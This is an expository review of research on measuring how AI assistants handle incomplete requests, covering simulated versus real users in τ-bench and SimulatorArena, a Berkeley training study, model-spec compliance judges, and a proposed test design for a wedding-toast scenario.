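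| User effort | Time spent reading and answering, and the user's own rating of the burden |
| Needless questions | The share of complete requests to which the assistant responds with a question |
| Missed questions | The share of incomplete requests with costly mistakes on which the assistant goes ahead without checking |
| Variety of options | The share of sets that include a good option for each likely kind of user |
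| Noticing errors | The share of planted mistakes that the user catches, and the share of correct work that the user accepts |

An evaluation should report needless and missed questions together, because an assistant can eliminate missed questions by always asking, or needless ones by never asking. VagueBench counts every missed question equally, but printing 200 invitations with a guessed date is much worse than guessing the tone of a toast. The count of missed questions should therefore include only requests where a wrong guess would have serious consequences.

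Time alone is an unreliable measure of effort, since a short session can mean the user gave up. Zhou, Sun and colleagues also had people rate the number of questions and the effort of answering them, which would help distinguish users who succeeded quickly from those who gave up.

In an experiment by Zheng and colleagues, users accepted faulty replies more readily after answering the assistant's questions, so a test without planted mistakes would make asking look better than it is. The share of correct work that users accept also matters, because a user who rejects everything catches every mistake.

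### 451 people and 31 simulators

Measuring all six with real people is slow and expensive, so researchers often use simulated users. Zhou, Sun and colleagues tested how well simulated users stand in for people by giving 451 participants and 31 simulators the same 165 τ-bench tasks with the same agent, GPT-5.2. The agent succeeded 63.6% of the time with people. It succeeded more often with most general-purpose simulators, up to 77.8% of the time.

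The simulators were easier to help than real people. Only 1% of GPT-4o's messages were short, compared with 29% of people's, and 49% were polite, compared with 15%. Simulators rarely complained when something went wrong, and they tended to give all their details at once. A person might write only that they need help with a return, while a simulator would add a full name, an email address and an order number. An assistant tested on such users encounters little missing information, which a test of clarifying questions needs.

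On the researchers' 100-point index of how closely simulators resemble people, the best simulator scored 76.0, while separate groups of people scored 92.7 when compared with one another. More capable models were not reliably more realistic. When the researchers told GPT-5-mini how real customers behave, some of its behavior became more like people's, but its overall score fell from 70.9 to 64.6.

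### Changing only the simulator

*Lost in Simulation* (Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues, 2026) kept GPT-4o as the agent on τ-bench's 115 shopping tasks and changed only the model that played the customer. The agent's success rate ranged from 67.0% with Claude Sonnet 3.7 playing the customer to 75.9% with Claude Sonnet 4.5. A developer could mistake a difference of that size for a real improvement in the agent.

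The researchers also recruited people in the United States, India, Kenya and Nigeria to do 18 of the tasks. The Americans succeeded 45.2% of the time. They succeeded 30.8% of the time on tasks where a simulator had failed in all five trial runs, and 39.0% of the time on those where it had succeeded in three of five. The simulator's success rate was therefore too low on the hardest tasks and too high on moderate ones. Part of this gap would appear even with a perfect simulator, because the researchers sorted the tasks by those five runs, and a simulator can fail a task five times partly through bad luck.

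Simulated results also matched some people better than others. Among Americans, the average gap between simulated and real success rates was 11.7 points for speakers of Standard American English and 20.3 for speakers of African American Vernacular English. When testing asking and offering, it matters just as much whether users know what they want. *Simulated Customers Never Walk Away* (2026) found that simulated customers differ less from group to group than real ones do, so a simulator could match the average user while making Anna, Ben and Carla too similar.

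### A better result for writing

Dou, Galley and colleagues (2025) report more encouraging results in *SimulatorArena*. They collected 909 conversations in which people worked with one of nine assistants on a maths problem or a document, such as an email, a blog post or a story. Participants rated the conversation and the finished document separately. A simulator then took the user's place, and a model judge rated the assistants.

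For documents, the simulator's ratings had a correlation of 0.55 with people's ratings of the conversation, where 1 means that both ranked the assistants in the same order. Giving the simulator a profile of each user, including their background, document preferences and writing style, raised the correlation to 0.70. *Training User Simulators with Latent Intrinsic Feedback* (2026) later found that specially trained simulators predict the same people's ratings better than prompted ones.

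The 0.70 is a correlation between 27 averages, one for each combination of assistant and document type. Averaging removes much of the disagreement between individuals. When two people used the same assistant on the same topic, their ratings differed by more than one point out of ten in 42.5% of cases. The profiles also came from those people's own conversations, and a developer testing a new assistant on new users wouldn't have them.

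People gave most of the assistants similar ratings for documents and clearly disliked only two, both small and weak. That pattern may account for part of the correlation. When Dou and colleagues used their best simulator to rate 18 assistants, 17 of them scored between 8.82 and 9.10 for the conversation. Differences that small would be little help in deciding whether an assistant should ask a question or offer two sketches.

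### How both findings can be true

Much of the conflict disappears once we separate how a simulator ranks assistants from the scores it gives them. If people give three assistants 5, 6 and 7 out of 10 and a simulator gives them 8, 8.5 and 9, the simulator's ranking is right but every score is too high. *SimulatorArena* mainly tests the ranking, while the two τ-bench studies test the scores themselves. The tasks also differ, since a document can be better or worse by degrees, while a τ-bench task either passes or fails.

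A simulator can even rank assistants in the wrong order if they differ in something it handles unrealistically. In the toast calculation, asking beats offering sketches when the simulated user can always answer, but loses if real users can answer only half the time. A simulator could therefore rank nine assistants that behave alike well and still be wrong about whether asking or offering is better.

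The assistant's wording can also distort the comparison. In *Reliable User Simulation in Complex Multi-Step Workflows* (2026), the same simulator completed 62.8% of its tasks when the assistant reported only success or failure, and 92.8% when the assistant repeated the details of each attempt, which reminded the simulator of what it had already tried. A stated assumption also repeats details, so it may help a forgetful simulator more than it helps Anna.

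Anna also has to object when an assumption is wrong. Huang (2026), in *Do Simulated Users Push Back Like Real Users?*, compared simulated user messages with real ones from the same points in ChatGPT conversations. Real users pushed back after 20.5% of the assistant replies that challenged their position and 8.2% of those that endorsed it. OpenAI's GPT-6 Luna, playing the user, pushed back 27.1% of the time in both cases. It reacted mainly to whether the assistant was factually right. Another GPT model and two Claude models came closer to real users' sensitivity to being challenged, but they pushed back too often overall. A simulator that reacts mainly to factual errors might not object to a wrong tone.

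Researchers' checks on user simulators often miss faults of this kind. *On Evaluating User Simulators for Interactive Agents* (Zhou, Hsu and colleagues, 2026) deliberately gave simulated users ten faults, such as pursuing the wrong goal or approving broken work. Three earlier sets of checks caught five or six of the ten, and their combined scores were higher for users who approved broken work than for normal ones. The researchers' own checks caught all ten, but they had designed the checks and the faults together. Their measures of group behaviour detected the approval of broken work when every simulated user did it, but did no better than chance when half did. A test that uses simulators to measure whether users notice errors should therefore compare how well the simulators and people notice them.

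### The Berkeley experiment

An unrealistic simulator might still be good enough for training an assistant. Suh, Raj and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying the Utility of User Simulators for Building Collaborative LLM Assistants*, tested this at Berkeley in May 2026. They started from one small model, Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, and trained four copies of it that differed only in the simulated user they practised with:

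- The first simulator was a language model prompted to role-play a user with a given goal.
- The second did the same but opened with a real user's first message.
- The third also received a personality, such as being impatient.
- The fourth was the same language model after further training on real users' messages from WildChat.

Everything else stayed the same. The conversations had up to five exchanges, and two model judges scored each one from 0 to 10. The judges had access to the user's goal, but the assistant did not.

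The researchers then recruited 283 people to write a blog post, a creative piece or a personal statement. Each person saw replies from two assistants side by side, chose the better one, and continued from it for at least five turns. The assistant trained with the basic role-player won 50.6% of the choices against the untrained model, no better than chance. The assistant trained with the simulator fitted to real messages won 58.1% against the untrained model and 57.3% against the assistant trained with the role-player, both statistically significant results.

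The people compared only three of the assistants. All five took WildBench, whose 1,024 requests each come with a checklist of about eleven things that a good answer should do:

| Simulated user in training | Checklist items met | Wins against the untrained model |
|---|---|---|
| None (untrained) | 51.1% | – |
| Role-player | 53.6% | 55.4% |
| Role-player with a real first message | 56.6% | 59.9% |
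| Role-player with a real first message and a personality | 57.7% | 61.3% |
| Fitted to real messages | 61.5% | 68.4% |

More realistic role-playing closed about half the gap. A larger role-playing model gave no clear further gain, but a larger simulator fitted to real messages raised the share of items met to 64.8%.

The difference between the fitted simulator's assistant and the basic role-player's was largest for creative writing, at 12.9 percentage points. It was 10.2 points for editing and not statistically significant for maths or coding. Suh and colleagues suggest that getting a correct answer depends mostly on the model's ability, whereas doing open-ended work well depends on adjusting to the user during the conversation.

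Swapping the simulators revealed a likely reason for the role-player's failure. The assistant trained with the role-player scored 88.5 out of 100 with that simulator, but 72.9 with the fitted one. The assistant trained with the fitted simulator scored 88.7 with the role-player and 82.5 with the fitted one. Training with the role-player had apparently taught its assistant to please one unusually cooperative user. Developers can run this swap cheaply before they recruit anyone.

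WildBench and the fitted simulator's training data come from the same collection of conversations, although they don't overlap, so the WildBench results may overstate that simulator's advantage. The human study avoids this problem and found a smaller advantage. But its participants judged one reply at a time, which can favour a draft over a useful question. The paper also doesn't report how often each assistant asked questions or offered options, so the experiment is evidence about which simulator to use, but not about whether an assistant should ask, offer or commit.

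It also complicates the earlier results on realism. Zhou, Sun and colleagues included UserLM-8B, a simulator built much like the fitted one at Berkeley, and it scored only 62.0 on their index, below most role-players. They think it followed τ-bench's detailed instructions poorly. A simulator can apparently be poor at playing a customer with a strict script and still be good for training an assistant on open-ended writing, so developers should check a simulator on the kind of work they will use it for.

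### Testing a model against its developer's rules

A developer can also test the choice without users by having a judge compare replies with the written rules. *SpecEval* automates this. One model reads a rule and writes requests meant to test it, the model under test replies, and a third model judges whether each reply complies, given the rule and examples of good and bad replies. The researchers kept 20 requests for each of 46 rules from OpenAI's Model Spec, or 920 in total.

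The main question was whether each company's model follows that company's rules, according to the company's own judge. Anthropic's model complied about 82% of the time, OpenAI's 76% and Google's 64%. These rates aren't a fair ranking of the companies, because each model faced different rules and a different judge.

Judges can also take a rule too literally. One of OpenAI's rules required the assistant to prevent imminent harm but give only generic advice. When a user asked how to resuscitate an unconscious friend, three models gave instructions, and all the judges marked the responses as violations.

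Judges have more room to disagree about the rule on clarifying questions, because asking "Funny or sincere?" and writing a finished toast could both comply with it. A judge who relies on the general advice would probably accept a toast with a stated assumption, while one who relies on the Valentine's card example might reject it. The right reply also depends on how badly a wrong guess would affect the user, and the judge knows nothing about the user.

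Studies of the whole document show how much judges can differ. In *Stress-Testing Model Specs Reveals Character Differences among Language Models* (2025), Claude 4 Sonnet found problems with 48.1% of 5,000 replies and OpenAI's o3 with 35.5%, mostly because they interpreted the rules differently. Human judges also disagreed in *SpecEval*. Three people labelled 60 replies, and two of the three pairs agreed about as often as chance would predict. *SpecEval* notes that such agreement scores come out low when most replies comply.

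As with simulators, rankings of models are more reliable than their absolute scores. In *BMMS* (2026), two judges ranked the models almost identically, but one put GPT-4o's rate of breaking strict rules at 22.5% and the other put it at 42.5%.

Developers can at least make the uncertainty visible. The judge in *SIGMA* (2026) first decides whether a rule applies, and the judges in *Aligning Judge Models to Be Logically Consistent Multi-Rule Interpreters* (2026) can answer that they are unsure. If judges were unsure about most toasts, OpenAI would know that its rule needs another example. Giving the judge the user's full brief would help more, because the judge could see what problems a wrong guess would have caused.

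### A test for the toast and 59 other requests

Suppose researchers collect 60 creative requests. Half are easy to correct, like a toast in a chat window. In the other half a mistake is expensive, because the assistant also sends the work to a printer. The test could run as follows:

1. **Write two versions of each request.** The incomplete version has only the task and one firm requirement, such as the groom's name. The complete version adds everything that the user could say. Anna gives the tone, the length and the subject to avoid. Ben says that he will know the right tone when he sees it, and Carla says that any decent toast will do.
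2. **Simulate three kinds of user.** Anna's preferences are known from the start, Ben's emerge as he sees drafts, and Carla has none. At least two different models should play each of them in turn, one of them fitted to real messages.
3. **Impose each response.** The same assistant follows an instruction to ask, to offer options or to commit. Two versions, three users and three responses make 18 conversations per request, or 1,080 for each simulator.
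4. **Plant a mistake in a third of the results.** For example, the toast might get the groom's name wrong.
5. **Let the assistant choose.** Without the instruction, the researchers can count needless and missed questions, and compare the assistant's choice with the response that worked best in step 3.
6. **Repeat part of step 3 with people.** Three people for each of the 18 combinations on 12 of the requests makes 648 conversations.

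Researchers can't instruct people to have an unformed preference, so they would have to recruit people who really need a wedding toast or a poster soon. Participants would quickly rate how clearly they know what they want and how much they care, and the researchers would use these two ratings to sort them into the three groups. A longer questionnaire might lead people with unformed preferences to form them. Afterwards, the researchers should point out any planted mistakes that participants missed, so that the mistakes don't end up in the real toast or poster.

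For documents, Dou and colleagues paid $6.50 per conversation with a person and $0.10 per conversation with a simulator. At those prices, the human check would cost about $4,200 and each simulated run about $110. The human check would give 36 conversations on incomplete requests for each combination of user type and response. If ratings typically vary by 1.5 points, a comparison between two responses would have a margin of error of about 0.7 points, which is small enough to detect the 1.9-point gap between asking Anna and committing, but not the 0.3-point gap between asking her and showing sketches.

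Zhou, Sun and colleagues recommend reporting whether the ranking and main conclusions still hold after such a check. If simulated preferences between responses differ from people's preferences for the same kind of user, researchers should rely on people's preferences.

| Response | Results that would favour it |
|---|---|
| Asking | Anna's final result improves by more than the question costs her, above all when mistakes are expensive, and she still catches the planted mistakes |
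| Offering options | Ben likes his final result better than after a question or a single draft, the options differ in kind, and he keeps his choice the next day |
| Committing | The final results are about equally good whatever the assistant does, or one correction makes them so, and committing takes the user the least effort |

The best way to handle an incomplete request depends on how common each kind of user is, as well as on the results for each kind, because all three send the same words. With the toast numbers for a serious mistake, asking is the best single policy if fewer than one user in eight has an unformed preference and more than about one in five has a known one. Otherwise, committing is best if more than two thirds of users are indifferent, and showing sketches is best if fewer are. The test recruits equal numbers of each kind, so the researchers would have to estimate the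 real proportions separately, for instance by giving the two quick ratings to a random sample of people who have just sent such a request.
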